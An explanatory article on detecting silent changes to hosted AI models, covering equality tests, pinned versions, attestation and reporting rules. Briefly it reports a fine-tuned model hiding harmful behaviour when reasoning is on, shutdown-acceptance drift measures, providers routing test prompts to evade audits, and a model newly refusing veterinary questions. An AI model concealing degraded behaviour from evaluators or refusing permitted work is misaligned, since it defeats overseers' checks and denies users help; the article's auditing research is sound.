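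### Checking a service against a trusted copy

Outsiders can also test whether a service runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing, the third method in the table, samples answers from the service and a trusted source, then checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues applied the test to services offering Llama models and found that a third of the endpoints deviated from the released weights.

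Other tests need fewer answers from the service but require a copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) explains the rank-based uniformity test, which takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the local copy. The test then ranks the service's answer among them by probability. If the service runs the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating the 100 answers by calculating how probable the service's answers are under the local copy. Neither test works for a closed model such as Claude, because outsiders have no copy.

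A test that finds no difference doesn't prove the models are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that such a result applies only to the prompts and sample size used. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

### What a detected change means

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. A safety fix, a new graphics chip and a damaging round of training can all change the same probabilities. In one of the live cases, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service divided text into tokens. If a company trains and deploys a new model every five hours, a sensitive test would detect a change almost every time. Such a test would be most useful for showing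 that a supposedly fixed model has changed.

Outsiders need stored prompts and earlier answers to find out what a change did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* makes this comparison for safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model accepts being shut down. It first measures how much results vary between tests of the unchanged model. It also cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same.

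The settings of such a test can hide a change. In the paper's main experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters learned from medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal even if three quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Outsiders should therefore test with reasoning both on and off, especially since many products turn it off to save money.

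### What a pinned version keeps fixed

A pinned version is a model that a provider promises to keep unchanged under a fixed name. In a 2023 passage quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it offered pinned versions because a new release could perform worse on some tasks, even though most measures had improved. A developer could keep using "gpt-4-0314" instead of "gpt-4", which pointed to the latest version.

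Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change. The surrounding infrastructure can change, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens, and these updates can cause what Anthropic describes as minor differences in behaviour. But Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

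*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's metadata could show when a system had changed. Some of OpenAI's responses included a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. The researchers sent the same prompt to six model names 69,600 times over two months. Each name, including the pinned ones, returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

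They conclude that the code can't identify the system an evaluator tested. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour kept changing. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, and many of the differences may not have affected the answers.

Two other studies did find behaviour changes under a pinned model name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how a GPT-4o evaluator influenced AI agents. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same dated name. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving software could also have caused the drop. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June and August and concluded that a model's behaviour can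 change even when its weights are pinned. One part of the bias had halved while another was unchanged, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary medicine.

### How long pinned versions last

Providers also withdraw pinned versions. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and promises at least a year of service for its newest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was available for 14 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews. But according to its schedule, it announced in October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining pinned versions of GPT-4o in January 2027, three months later.

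Some models have no pinned version. In *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for a dated version of GPT-5's chat model so that others could reproduce published results. A rapid update cycle encourages a company to serve only its latest checkpoint, which also leaves researchers without a pinned version for reproducing results.

### Experiments, leaderboards and safety reports

When a researcher fails to reproduce a published result on a hosted model, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may differ, or the model may have changed. After the model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can find out which. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers. It has committed to preserving the weights long-term and hopes to make old models available again. Restoring access would solve much of the problem. Until then, a paper should give the exact model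 name, all settings and the dates of testing, and publish the model's answers so that others can at least regrade them.

When a leaderboard uses a model as judge, both the judge and the models it ranks can change. Pinning the judge to one version removes only part of the uncertainty. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed about 5 of 45 pairwise rankings. But each pinned judge also contradicted itself when run again, on about 5% of items for one version and 15% for the other.

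A safety report describes one checkpoint in one configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who tests a model before release and cannot confirm that the public later receives the same one. They also cite reports from late 2025 that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. Regulators demanded corrections, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had deployed as a fix.

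Their strongest remedy is cryptographic attestation. The provider runs the model in secure hardware that signs each answer together with a code calculated from the weights and settings, so any change to them produces a different code. This would let an auditor confirm a model's identity without seeing its weights, but it needs the provider's cooperation, and AI services don't yet have the necessary equipment at scale. For a model that changes every few hours, attestation would show only that the audited version had been replaced, and the auditor would still have to decide whether the new one needs another audit.

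### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Current rules set the threshold for reporting a change with words such as "material" and "substantial" more often than with numbers. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most advanced ones. A company that signs the chapter has to update its report on a model when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. One example is further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It also has to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include models whose abilities and tendencies have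 not changed.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. The risk assessments it requires concern catastrophic harm, so a report on a model that had become much more flattering might not mention the flattery. OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates goes further, but it is voluntary.

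Early company policies set numerical thresholds for retesting models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full new assessment once effective computing power had increased fourfold since the last one, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures illustrate how such a rule can work but may not reflect current practice.

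As with lost accuracy or weakened refusals, small updates can add up to a large change without any of them crossing a legal threshold if a company compares each one only with the version before it. Anthropic's 2024 rule avoided this by measuring change from the last fully assessed model. The European code also offers some protection because it tests whether the original case for accepting the risks still holds, and small changes can together undermine that case.

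The six-month report is a useful backstop, but it is slow. A company that updates weekly would release about 26 versions between reports, and one that updates every five hours would release about 880. Rules for plans declared in advance, such as those for medical devices, can require each update to meet fixed criteria. A simple equivalent for general-purpose models would be to compare every candidate with the last fully assessed checkpoint and repeat the assessment when the total difference passes a published limit.
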